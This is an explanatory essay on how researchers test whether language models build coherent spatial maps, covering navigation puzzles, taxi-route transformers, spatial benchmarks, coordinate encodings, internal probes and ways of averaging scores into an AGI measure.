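> Every room is a square of the same size, and each door leads straight into the next room. You start in a room with a drum. You go south to a room with an easel, east to a room with a fern, west to the easel, north to the drum, west to a room with a clock, and south to a room with a barrel, where you notice a closed door in the east wall. You go south to a room with an anvil, north to the barrel, north to the clock, east to the drum, south to the easel and east to the fern.

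The tester then asks for a map of the rooms, the direction from the fern to the anvil, and the shortest route between them if the closed door is unlocked. This is the correct map, with north at the top:

| West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | Drum | |
| Barrel | Easel | Fern |
| Anvil | | |

The anvil is two rooms west and one room south of the fern, so it lies roughly to the south-west. Nobody in the description goes through the closed door, but the easel is directly east of the barrel, so the door must connect those two rooms. The shortest route is then west, west and south. A model that only retraces the steps in the description will give the route west, north, west, south and south, which takes five moves instead of three.

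One correct answer could be luck, so a tester can use a short script to produce hundreds of new building layouts. The tester can also rotate a building by 90 degrees, so that every "north" becomes "east", or rename the objects in it. If a model does much worse after one of these changes, it was relying on something other than the layout.

Using an invented building only rules out the possibility that the model remembered the answer. Even a perfect score wouldn't show broad ability, because a program of a few lines can track coordinates by adding or subtracting one for each move.

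### Early experiments

Early tests of this kind used GPT-4 and ChatGPT. Eisenstein, in *A test of artificial intelligence*, describes how Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft Research gave GPT-4 dozens of challenges, including navigating a virtual map from written instructions. They published the results in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* in 2023. Melanie Mitchell, who studies complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, told Eisenstein that the experiments were not reproducible, because it was unclear which version of GPT-4 the team had tested or how OpenAI had trained it. This seriously weakens the evidence for such a large claim.

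*A Glimpse in ChatGPT Capabilities and its impact for AI research* (2023) describes an experiment in which a person told ChatGPT what it would see as it explored a flat. ChatGPT started in a dining room with two doors and had to list the rooms it found and say which two rooms each door connected. Such a list shows which rooms are connected, but not where they are. The room names also give hints about the layout, since a dining room is often next to a kitchen. The six rooms above contain objects such as a drum and an anvil because these give no such hints.

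### Taxi routes through Manhattan

The best-known study of this kind is *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), by Vafa, Chen and colleagues. They took the start and end points of real taxi rides in Manhattan and calculated routes between them over a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They wrote each route as a start, a destination and a list of compass directions. Then they trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, to predict the next direction. The transformers had to learn the city's layout from these directions alone, without a map.

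By ordinary standards, the networks did very well. Given a new pairing of start and destination, they produced a valid route 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route 97 per cent of the time. A probe could identify the current intersection from each network's internal activations more than 90 per cent of the time.

However, a system can make valid moves without keeping track of its position. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. A program that picks columns at random uses no information about the board, but if each column holds 1,000 discs, its next move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions, because columns are rarely full.

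They therefore tested whether the networks treated the same place consistently. If two routes reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination, the same onward routes are possible from there. In the six-room building, the barrel room has the same exits whether you come from the clock or the anvil. A network scores 1 on this test if it always allows the same continuations after both routes. They also added detours by overriding some of a network's moves with other valid ones, and checked whether it still reached the destination by a valid route.

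| Routes used in training | Same-place score | Valid routes, no detours | Detour chance of 1% per move | 10% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 0.10 | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest routes with altered street lengths | 0.05 | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random routes | 0.50 | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed the street map implied by 6,400 routes from the network trained on random routes. The software kept the real intersections and added a false street only when a route couldn't be explained without it. The resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that would have needed flyovers. A few slips in an otherwise correct map wouldn't account for this, because when the researchers put errors into real routes at the same rate, the reconstructed map was much closer to Manhattan.

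A system with an incoherent map can still cope with detours. In the table, the network that produced the map with the flyovers coped best, completing 97 per cent of its routes even when the researchers could override half its moves. The networks trained on efficient routes coped less well, probably because they had seen too few examples of recovering from a wrong turn, since shortest routes don't contain any.

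These networks were small and learned nothing except directions, so the results may not apply to a large language model. However, Vafa and colleagues found a similar inconsistency in language models, using a puzzle about seating three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle, but when two sets of clues left the same seating arrangements possible, it often allowed different further clues after each set. It scored only 0.21 for consistency.

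Even thousands of correct answers therefore don't show that a system has a coherent cognitive map. A more direct test is to describe the same six rooms through two different walks and check that the answers agree. Blocking a door is also useful. If the door between the clock and the drum is locked, the way from the clock to the drum is south, east and north, through two rooms that a model repeating its old route would never enter.

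### Sketches and shortcuts

*Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?* (Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues, 2025) tested leading language models on 15 tasks based on experiments with people and animals, and its answer was "Not yet". In the large-scale tasks of the paper's benchmark, SPACE, a model sees a walkthrough of one of ten artificial environments and then has to use what it saw. The walkthrough can be a series of first-person images, a series of overhead views that each cover 2.5 by 2.5 metres, or the same overhead views written as text characters. Even with the overhead views, the model still has to join them up.

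In the map sketching task, the model chooses the correct sketch from four rather than drawing one, so guessing scores 25 per cent. In the shortcut task, the walkthrough takes a roundabout route to a goal, and the model then has to get there by a shorter route it hasn't seen. If it reaches the goal, its score is the length of the shortest route divided by the length of its own. In the six rooms, taking five moves instead of three would score 0.6. The table gives the best model score for each format.

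| Walkthrough | Sketches, people | Sketches, best model | Shortcuts, best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person images | 97% | 33% | 6% |
| Overhead images | 100% | 45% | 26% |
| Overhead views as text | 67% | 52% | 27% |

The best models were GPT-4o, GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024 or earlier. Random moves scored zero on the shortcut task. Ramakrishnan and colleagues didn't report human scores for it. They checked that the models could interpret the images and text in questions that needed no spatial reasoning, so the low scores probably weren't due to unreadable input. With text, several models scored over 95 per cent at finding target characters in a grid, about as well as people. But GPT-4o completed only about a fifth of the text mazes, even though it was given the whole maze.

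People did much worse with text than with images. A model can come close to human performance on a text map partly because people find it hard to learn a layout from rows of characters.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues concluded that the models of the time fell short of the spatial intelligence of animals. *CheeseBench* (2026), a set of tasks adapted from laboratory experiments on rodents, suggests that this conclusion is out of date, at least for the tasks it covers. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in 87 per cent of trials, GPT-5.2 in 76 per cent and the older GPT-4.1 in 56 per cent. The clearest change was in the radial arm maze, where an animal should collect food from several corridors without going back into those it has emptied. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded in every trial of this task, and the best open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) in 10 per cent.

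An agent can solve that maze by keeping a list of the corridors it has visited, so success doesn't require a map. The newest models weren't better at every task. In one where the agent has to learn a response from rewards, the open-weight model Qwen2.5-VL-32B succeeded 95 per cent of the time, while most of the leading models managed only 10 to 40 per cent. *CheeseBench* suggests that the leading models were slower to try things out, which left them too few of the 50 allowed steps to learn the response.

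### Drawing a letter and recognising it

*LTD-Bench* (2025), a test from the Chinese company Tencent, has models draw pictures themselves, to show what multiple-choice sketches can't. In the easiest tasks, they draw a letter or digit as a grid of 0s and 1s, with 1s marking the filled squares. Harder tasks require Python code that draws a character from curves, or an object such as a cat with pointed ears. In other tasks, models get a finished grid or program and have to identify the character it shows.

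| Model | Draws the character on a grid | Recognises the character on a grid |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82% | 69% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 85% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 81% | 42% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46% | 11% |

A person who can draw a K on squared paper can also recognise one, but GPT-4.1-mini was more than twice as good at drawing characters as at recognising them. This is another case of a model giving right answers without having a representation that works for related questions. The model may have seen many grids of letters next to their names, which would help it produce a familiar pattern but wouldn't help much with a slightly different one.

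Longer reasoning helped with recognition but not with drawing. Across the two kinds of grid and code task, Llama 3.3 scored 15 per cent on recognition, while a version further trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 33 per cent. The drawing score, which also included the objects, was 37 per cent for the original and 34 per cent for the further trained version.

The drawing scores are probably a little too high. For characters, *LTD-Bench* averages the marks of human judges and GPT-4.1, which was more lenient. It accepted 60 per cent of Llama's grid drawings, while people accepted 32 per cent. Letters are also among the most familiar shapes, so the test measures the ability to put shapes on a grid more than the ability to work out an unknown layout. All of these models are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can draw.

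### The notes an agent keeps

In practice, a model exploring a place works with a harness, which may keep notes for it. *Thinking on Maps* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested how much these notes matter. The researchers turned blocks from 15 cities into 20-by-20 grids, each with roads and 9 to 21 places such as cafés. The agent could see only the 5-by-5 area around it. After visiting every place, it answered multiple-choice questions about directions, distances, the nearest place, the most crowded area and the shortest route. Guessing would score 25 per cent.

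The order in which the agent explored made little difference. GPT-5.2 scored 44 to 46 per cent overall under three different strategies, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored about 79 per cent under all of them. The form of the notes mattered much more, as GPT-5.2's scores show:

| Notes available to GPT-5.2 | Direction | Distance | Shortest route | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The full dialogue | 53% | 20% | 50% | 44% |
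| An ordered list of places and routes | 75% | 82% | 92% | 78% |
| A graph of which places connect | 32% | 33% | 92% | 49% |
| A map with estimated positions | 43% | 45% | 93% | 59% |

The ordered list took up about half as much memory as the full dialogue and raised GPT-5.2's score by 34 percentage points. This suggests that much of GPT-5.2's problem was probably finding the relevant facts in a long transcript.

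With the graph, GPT-5.2 chose the shortest route 92 per cent of the time but did only slightly better than guessing on direction. The graph shows which places connect, which is enough to plan a route without knowing which way is north. A tester who asked only for routes would have wrongly concluded that the agent had a map. The map with estimated positions didn't help much with directions either, which is more surprising because directions can be read from a map. The estimated positions may have been wrong, or GPT-5.2 may have been bad at using them.

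The researchers designed the notes, so the scores partly measure their software. The city blocks are real, so a model might remember where some of the cafés are, though the coarse grids make such memories less useful. The preprint still has placeholders for some quotations from the models' reasoning, so its explanation of why better notes help is less convincing than its scores.

Wei and colleagues also concluded that spatial reasoning stops improving once models reach a certain level. They based this on different versions of Claude and different sizes of Qwen, a narrow selection. GPT-5.2's large lead over GPT-4.1 on the rodent tasks is a reason to doubt that the conclusion holds generally.

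### Exploring new rooms

The most informative recent test, *Theory of Space* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), presents the same invented rooms to models as text and as images. It uses 100 generated layouts, each with three connected rooms and 12 objects. The model decides where to go and when to look, and can see only a 90-degree section of its surroundings at once. In the text version, it gets rough descriptions such as "chair is front-left and near". After at most 20 steps, it answers nine kinds of question. One kind asks for the coordinates of every object, which amounts to a map.

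| | Map, from text | All tasks, from text | Map, from images | All tasks, from images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People without instruments | 67% | 87% | 93% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 81% | 82% | 64% | 57% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 72% | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69% | 66% | 37% | 30% |

All three models made better maps from text than unaided people did. In SPACE, the best model from 2024 did much worse than people at choosing a sketch after a text walkthrough. The tasks differ, so this isn't a proper before-and-after comparison, but one of the gaps between models and people in text mapping seems to have closed.

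The human figures come from only three people, who each did a few layouts. When they could use instruments such as protractors and compasses, their maps were perfect in both versions. The models could use up to 32,768 tokens, enough to write out pages of calculations, so people with instruments may be the fairer comparison. Even Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than they did.

The gap with images was still very large, partly because the models often misjudged which way objects faced. When Zhang and colleagues asked for an updated map after every step, the models also often replaced correct positions with wrong ones. When the researchers supplied the true map instead, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered about 95 per cent of the questions correctly, so they could use a good map but had trouble building one and keeping it accurate.

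Deciding where to look was a separate weakness. GPT-5.2 scored 90 per cent from text when given the observations of a simple program that explored the rooms thoroughly, and its maps scored 96 per cent. When it explored for itself, it scored 72 per cent overall, and it tended to go through each new door before it had finished looking round the room it was in. Gemini 3 Pro looked round more carefully, and its score fell less. GPT-5.2's score from text also fell with more rooms, from 78 per cent with two to 66 per cent with four.

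For a claim about general intelligence, the weakness in exploring matters more than the errors in reading images, because it concerns how a system learns something new. In the image version, a simple program could see everything it needed in about 9 steps, while the models took about 14 or more. Under Chollet's definition in particular, an agent that learns a building in 9 steps has an advantage over one that needs 14 to make an equally good map. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better.

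Zhang and colleagues also moved or turned some of the objects after the agent had finished exploring, then sent it back to find the changes. Models often kept an object's old position on their maps even after seeing it somewhere else, especially when working from images. A tester can try a text version with the six rooms by saying that someone has swapped the fern and the clock, then asking for the map again.

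## Why space is hard for models trained on text

GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro could use a correct map of some rooms but had trouble making one themselves. Several things could make building a map hard for a model trained on text, and anyone judging a bad map needs to know which of them applies. For example, a calculator can fix bad arithmetic, but a limit of learning from text could affect every language model.

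### Coordinates as strings of tokens

A language model usually receives a coordinate as text, split into several tokens. At the equator, longitudes 9.9999° and 10.0001° are about 22 metres apart, but they share no digits. Changing one digit of 10.0001° to make 19.0001° moves the point about 1,000 km. *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* (Chu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model given coordinates as text therefore has to work out from examples which places are close together, while also learning what is at each place.

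One way to test this explanation is to change the encoding but keep the same model. *From Symbolic to Geometric* (Chu, Azarijoo and colleagues, June 2026) did this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. A separate encoder turned each road, building or county into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its shape and location. The vector took the place of a single token in the question. The researchers trained one copy of the model with vectors and another with coordinates written as text.

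| Model | Form of the locations | Finding the nearest object, Los Angeles | How two areas relate, US counties and states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained for the task | Text | 22% | 50% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | Text | 22% | 53% |
| ChatGPT 5.1 | Text | 70% | 49% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Text | 77% | 34% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained for the task | Vectors | 84% | 87% |

The two trained copies of Qwen3-8B give the most useful comparison because they started from the same model. Training on text coordinates barely improved answers to these questions, while training on vectors improved them greatly. However, the encoder did much of the geometric processing. A small network that took the vectors directly as input, with no language model, scored 97 per cent on the US areas.

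The comparison with ChatGPT is less fair, because ChatGPT mostly answered without working through the calculation. Even so, ChatGPT and Gemini made smaller errors than the vector model when estimating the areas of buildings in Beijing.

### Neighbourhoods left out of training

In November, Chu and colleagues tested whether the encoding also affects what a model can infer about places missing from its training data. They trained three open models on descriptions of locations from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London, leaving out parts of each city, and then had the models describe places in both the included and the withheld areas. The scores for Los Angeles measure how close each answer was in meaning to the real description, and higher scores are better.

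| Model | Included areas, text | Included areas, vectors | Withheld areas, text | Withheld areas, vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | 0.558 | 0.556 | 0.533 | 0.552 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.562 | 0.554 | 0.535 | 0.543 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.557 | 0.552 | 0.542 | 0.545 |

The models remembered places slightly better with text, but did slightly better on new places with vectors. This makes sense because an exact string of digits works well as a label for a description the model has already seen, but gives less information about what is nearby. The London results were similar, except that GPT-OSS also remembered places better with vectors. On a second measure, based on shared words, Qwen3.5 did better with text in the withheld parts of Los Angeles.

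These differences are small. Choosing a description at random scored 0.441 in the included areas, and copying the descriptions of the four nearest training locations scored 0.521 in the withheld ones. The models trained on text coordinates beat the copying method too, so they had learned something about how neighbourhoods vary across the city. Text coordinates seem to make the task harder, but they don't prevent a model from generalising.

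### What the text leaves out

People usually describe places by their relations to other places. They might write that Portugal is west of Spain or that a village is near a river, but they rarely describe the shape of the border or the bend in the river. Many different maps would therefore fit the same description.

Text does contain some coordinates. *Coordinates from Context* (Masis and O'Connor, 2025) cites a finding that 19 per cent of documents in Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers often use for training, contain geospatial data. Google Maps links are a prominent source, and often include a place's name and coordinates. But such a link gives only a single point, not the shape of the place.

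Masis and O'Connor tested recall of locations separately from reasoning about them, using 1,000 places from Wikipedia. In the recall test, a model received a place's name and country and had to give the rectangle of latitude and longitude that encloses it. In the reasoning test, it received a description without the name, such as "about midway between Winsford and Crewe", and the coordinates of the places mentioned in the description. The table gives the average error in the position of the rectangle's centre.

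| Model | From the name | From the description and coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 333 km | 36 km |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 222 km | 83 km |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 264 km | 92 km |

Masis and O'Connor conclude that these models reason about locations better than they recall them. I think the figures make the reasoning look better than it is. Winsford and Crewe are only a few kilometres apart, so a model that repeated the coordinates of one of them would have a very small error. The rectangles also overlapped poorly with the real ones, with an F1 score of about 0.25 at best, where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 405B even did slightly better from the description alone, with an error of 69 km. The test is stronger evidence that the models didn't know where many of the places were.

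GPSBench, the February 2026 test by Truong and colleagues, also suggests that models learn more about places that people write about more. When asked which city was at a given location, the 14 models were right 14.7 per cent of the time in North America and 2.6 per cent in South Asia. Their ability to calculate distances varied much less between regions. Familiar names can also mislead a model. GPT-4.1 failed to identify Rye, in Australia, as the odd one out in a list of places because it interpreted the name as the English town.

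The models don't seem to have memorised a table of coordinates, which was one suggested explanation for the land-or-water maps. Truong and colleagues gave them a city's name and its latitude from the GeoNames database and asked for the longitude. On average, the models came within 0.1° of the correct longitude only 8.3 per cent of the time.

### From Tokyo to Sydney

A model that knows exactly where two cities are may still have to calculate the distance and direction between them. One example in GPSBench uses Tokyo, at 35.6762° north and 139.6503° east, and Sydney, at 33.8688° south and 151.2093° east. If φ stands for latitude, λ for longitude and Δ for a difference between the two cities, the distance d comes from:

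a = sin²(Δφ ÷ 2) + cos φ₁ × cos φ₂ × sin²(Δλ ÷ 2)

d = 2 × 6,371 km × arcsin(√a)

The number 6,371 is the Earth's radius in kilometres. South counts as negative, so the latitudes differ by 69.5450°, while the longitudes differ by 11.5590°. Then:

a = 0.3253 + 0.8123 × 0.8303 × 0.0101 = 0.3321

d = 2 × 6,371 × 0.6142 = 7,826 km

The bearing is the direction in which the shortest route sets off, measured clockwise from north:

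bearing = atan2(sin Δλ × cos φ₂, cos φ₁ × sin φ₂ − sin φ₁ × cos φ₂ × cos Δλ)

The function atan2 is a version of the inverse tangent that uses the signs of both inputs to find the right direction. For these cities the inputs are 0.1664 and −0.9271, which give a bearing of 169.8°, slightly east of due south.

Neither calculation requires any knowledge of Tokyo or Sydney, but without a calculator the model has to get several sines, cosines and products right. One slip can ruin the answer. If the model drops the minus sign from Sydney's latitude, the distance comes out at about 1,070 km.

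GPSBench has 57,800 questions of 17 types. Nine types need only calculation, and the other eight also need some geography. The scores for four of the calculation tasks vary enormously:

| Task | Average of 14 models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between two points | 91% | 99.9% |
| Bearing | 78% | 99.9% |
| Point part of the way along a route | 16% | 71% |
| Area of a polygon | 11% | 43% |

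Finding a point partway along a route is hard because the Earth is curved. The point 30 per cent of the way from London to New York by the shortest route is at 53.8° north, further north than either city. A model that simply interpolated between the two cities' latitudes would get 48.3°. When asked for areas, GPT-4.1 often named the right method but failed to carry it out. It gave the area of a polygon in Australia as 2.2 million square kilometres, when the correct figure was about 372,000.

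Some of these failures are too small to matter on a map. The route task allowed an error of only 0.01°, and GPT-4.1 failed one question by about 8 km on a route between the United States and Venezuela. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off or set to low, so they could probably have done better. Weak calculation could explain a wrong distance or bearing, but it doesn't explain why a model puts Nairobi in the sea, because listing remembered coordinates doesn't require trigonometry.

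### One token after another

People often sketch an outline lightly and then adjust it, but a language model writes one coordinate at a time, each continuing from the ones before. If it puts the Horn of Africa too far east, it has to continue the coast from there or make an awkward jump. This could explain why the outlines GPT-4 drew in 2023 crossed themselves, though poor knowledge of where each point lies could also explain it.

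A study of GPS traces suggests that working in order need not be a serious obstacle. Truong, Lau and Qi (2025), in *Understanding the Geospatial Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs*, removed a stretch from each recorded journey and asked models to fill it in. The models received the nearby roads as text, with coordinates and intersections. They first planned a route and then wrote coordinates for each step. The score, out of 100, measures how much of the model's path and the recorded one lay within 10 metres of each other.

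GPT-4.1 scored 63.3, compared with 65.0 for Google Maps and 45.4 for a straight line. Google Maps lost marks partly because people don't always take the best route, so its score isn't an upper limit. In 76 per cent of cases, all the roads in GPT-4.1's plan connected. Asking for everything at once had worked badly, which suggests that models need to plan before they write coordinates. A model that can draft and revise should have even less trouble.

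### Reading a map from inside the network

Language models contain more geographical information than their answers suggest. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside Meta's Llama-2 models. They put about 40,000 place names through each model and recorded the activations, the numbers a network computes internally, at the last token of each name. Then they trained a probe to predict latitude and longitude as weighted sums of those activations. Training chooses the weights W that minimise:

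‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²

Each row of A contains the activations for one place, and the same row of Y contains its true latitude and longitude. The first part of the formula is the prediction error. The second penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise individual places, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Gurnee and Tegmark tested the probe on places left out of its training data. For the largest Llama-2 model, it accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in coordinates around the world, 86 per cent in the United States and 36 per cent in New York City. A more flexible probe did barely better on the world data, so weighted sums were enough to read the coordinates.

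The probe might have supplied some of the geography itself. If the network recorded only which country each place is in, the probe could still learn during training where Kenya is and put every Kenyan town in the middle of it. To check for this, Gurnee and Tegmark left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place in that country, they measured the share of other places whose predicted locations were closer to its true location than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The result was 16 per cent when the country was left out and 7 per cent when it was included.

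The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but not at the right coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the network represents position itself, but accept that the network might instead represent groups of places that don't follow national borders.

Much simpler systems contain similar information. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers for a word, calculated from the words that appear near it. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) shows that a probe can estimate a place's rough coordinates from the vector for its name. The vectors for southern places are similar to those for words such as "madagascar" and "dengue", which helps the probe estimate latitude. The words with vectors most similar to those for northern places include "theorem" and "xerox", which are harder to interpret as geography.

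*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation. If a continuous quantity affects which words appear together, a linear probe can recover that quantity from word vectors. Latitude could well be such a quantity, because people write about different weather, crops and neighbours in different parts of the world. A probe can therefore succeed on a system that can't reason about space.

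### The globe

Latitude and longitude put a break in the map at 180°. Points at 179.9° east and 179.9° west are only 22 km apart at the equator, but their longitudes differ by almost 360 if we write west as negative. A globe avoids this by giving each place three coordinates:

x = cos φ × cos λ, y = cos φ × sin λ, z = sin φ

In *There is a globe in your LLM* (2024), LessWrong user jacob_drori trained a probe to predict the locations of places from the activations of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On places the probe hadn't been trained on, its average error was 535 miles (about 860 km), measured in a straight line through the Earth. He had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model couldn't name their country, which probably made the error smaller. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) found signs that a model may represent longitude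 as a loop, with a correlation of 0.93.

The probe can't show that the model uses its information about locations when it answers a question. To find out, researchers have to change the information and see whether the answers change. Gurnee and Tegmark did this with a single neuron that tracked when songs, films and books came out. When they set its value themselves, the model's predictions of the decade changed. This is good evidence that the model used the information, but it concerns dates, not locations.

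Models also sometimes fail to use the spatial information they have. GPT-4 could give accurate coordinates for two cities and still get the direction between them wrong. In the taxi-route study, a probe could identify the current intersection even in models whose implied street maps were incoherent. Outsiders can't run probes on leading commercial systems such as GPT-6 Astra, because probing requires access to a model's weights.

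### Which weaknesses are likely to last

Weak calculation is probably the easiest to fix. In the Qwen3 family, the average score on GPSBench's calculation tasks rose from 33 per cent with 8 billion weights to 55 per cent with 235 billion, and GPT-5.1 got 84 per cent. Extra training on the test's own question types helped with some of the hardest tasks, raising Qwen3-30B's score on areas from 0 to 26 per cent. But it also lowered the model's score on bearings from 91 to 78 per cent and made it worse at telling apart places with the same name.

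Tools are a better solution for most purposes, since a few lines of code give exact distances. They are also faster than reasoning in text. In the June paper, Chu and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B took about 140 seconds to reason through a distance question in text, 22 seconds with an external tool, and about 2 seconds with vectors.

Vectors may also solve the problem of representing coordinates as text, but a developer has to build them into the model. Images have been less successful so far. The June paper tested an image-based model trained on the same kinds of question. It was about as good as ChatGPT at estimating road lengths in Los Angeles, but found the nearest object only 22 per cent of the time. Astra also did much better with city maps as text than as images.

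Missing facts are the problem most likely to last, because no model, however large, can recover a boundary that its training data doesn't contain or imply. Larger models know more places, but the gains can be small. Qwen3 with 8 billion weights named the right city from its coordinates 1 per cent of the time, and the version with 235 billion weights did so 2.8 per cent of the time.

A model can look up missing locations, but its accuracy then depends on the coordinates it finds. In Masis and O'Connor's test, a small Llama model trained for the task located places with an average error of 28 km when it had correct coordinates for the places mentioned. The average error rose to 152 km when the coordinates came from Google Maps.

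A bad map of an obscure district is weak evidence against general intelligence, because a person who had only read about the district might not draw it any better. A wrong layout is stronger evidence when the model has the right coordinates and a calculator, since neither missing facts nor bad arithmetic would explain the error.

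## Combining many tests into a measure of breadth

Even a clear failure to work out a layout is evidence about only one ability. To judge whether a system has general intelligence, a tester has to measure many abilities and present the results as a profile. Language models tend to have a jagged profile, with some abilities far above human level and others far below it. The hard part is choosing which abilities to include and deciding how much the gaps matter.

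### The well-educated adult

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a system that can do as wide a range of mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and do them at least as well. Gary Marcus, who asked ChatGPT for the map of states with major ports, is a coauthor.

The list of abilities comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. The theory is based on a century of research in which psychologists gave people many kinds of mental tests and looked for groups of tests on which the same people did well. It has three layers, with the general factor *g* at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow it.

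Hendrycks and colleagues adapted the broad abilities into ten components worth 10 points each, so the total is a percentage, with 100 per cent meaning AGI. Each component has smaller parts. In mathematics, for example, arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability and calculus are worth 2 points each, and a system with only basic competence in one of them gets 1 point for it.

| Component | What it covers | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
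|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, society, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Letters, comprehension, composition, correct usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information during a task | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
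| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling ideas quickly without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Interpreting and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-5 lost 43 points in total, 10 of them on long-term storage. In these tests, the model must recall something, such as a phone number or the plot of a story, in a new session after the equivalent of at least a day or two of other activity. GPT-5 lost another 7 points on speed, partly because time spent "thinking" about an easy question counts against it.

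Developers can partly hide a model's missing ability by relying on another. For instance, they often put a whole project's files into the model's input so that it doesn't need to remember them. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that this one is expensive and fails on work that builds up over weeks.

These scores are out of date. In August 2026 the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the 57 per cent doesn't show how GPT-6 Astra or its rivals would score. Anyone can grade a newer model, because the scheme consists mostly of tasks that a person can set and mark by hand. But graders may disagree about what counts as passing, and they can't exactly repeat the original test of induction, worth 4 points, because it used two private sets of puzzles. How far a reader can rely on a newer score therefore depends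 on who gave it and which tests they used.

### How much a perfect map would add

No component covers maps. The abilities that someone might hope to judge from a map are spread over three components, and each part requires other skills too:

| Part | Points | Other tasks in it |
|---|---|---|
| Producing complicated images | 1 | A horse with eight legs, a labelled diagram of an elephant |
| Visual reasoning | 2 | Rotating and folding shapes mentally, reading charts and clocks |
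| Spatial scanning | 1 | Solving mazes, counting people in a picture |
| Spatial navigation memory | 1 | Knowing what is to the left in a filmed kitchen |
| Recall of designs | 1 | Redrawing a circuit diagram about two days later |

A system that did all of this perfectly would get 6 points out of 100. Software that drew perfect maps and did nothing else would probably get none, because it would fail on the horse and the mazes. Knowing geography wouldn't help much either, because human geography is one of five subjects that can earn the 2 points for social science, and any two are enough. The sample questions are also about deserts and birth rates rather than the positions of countries.

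GPT-5 scored nothing for visual reasoning, spatial scanning or recall of designs, which together are worth 4 of the 6 points. The published scores don't show whether it already had the other 2, for complicated images and navigation. Perfect spatial ability would therefore have raised its total from 57 to between 61 and 63.

Under this scheme, a system that fails every spatial test loses 6 per cent of the total score. Arithmetic, algebra and geometry together carry the same weight, although 6 per cent seems low to anyone who thinks a sense of space is basic to intelligence.

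### Two ways to average

The total is the arithmetic mean of the ten component scores. Using it assumes that abilities can make up for each other point for point, so that scoring 20 percentage points higher in mathematics cancels scoring 20 points lower in memory.

A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead, with each written as a fraction of 1, and takes the tenth root:

geometric mean = (s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10)

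A geometric mean lets abilities make up for each other in proportion, so doubling one score cancels the halving of another, but nothing can make up for a zero. If nine components are at 100 per cent and one is at 0, the geometric mean is 0, while the arithmetic mean is 90 per cent.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean flatters uneven systems and proposes a stricter average. It uses a family of means with an adjustable exponent p:

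mean with exponent p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) ÷ 10)^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, and as p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean. At −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates the result for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results.

| Profile | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Fourati's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten components at 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
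| Nine at 100%, one at 10% | 91% | 79% | 77% |
| Nine at 100%, one at 0% | 90% | 0% | 38% |
| GPT-5 | 57% | 0% | 24% |
| GPT-4 | 27% | 0% | 7% |

Fourati started from an arithmetic mean of 58 per cent for GPT-5 rather than 57, which makes little difference. His geometric mean of 16 per cent is more confusing. His formula replaces each zero with a tiny number so that the calculation doesn't break down at negative exponents, and making that number a thousand times smaller would halve the geometric mean.

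There is a good case for a stricter mean. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine held back by its weakest parts, which is hard to reconcile with adding up the scores. They also concede that a system that scored 90 per cent overall but zero on long-term storage would have a kind of amnesia. Such an assistant could answer exam questions very well and still need to be told about the same client again every morning.

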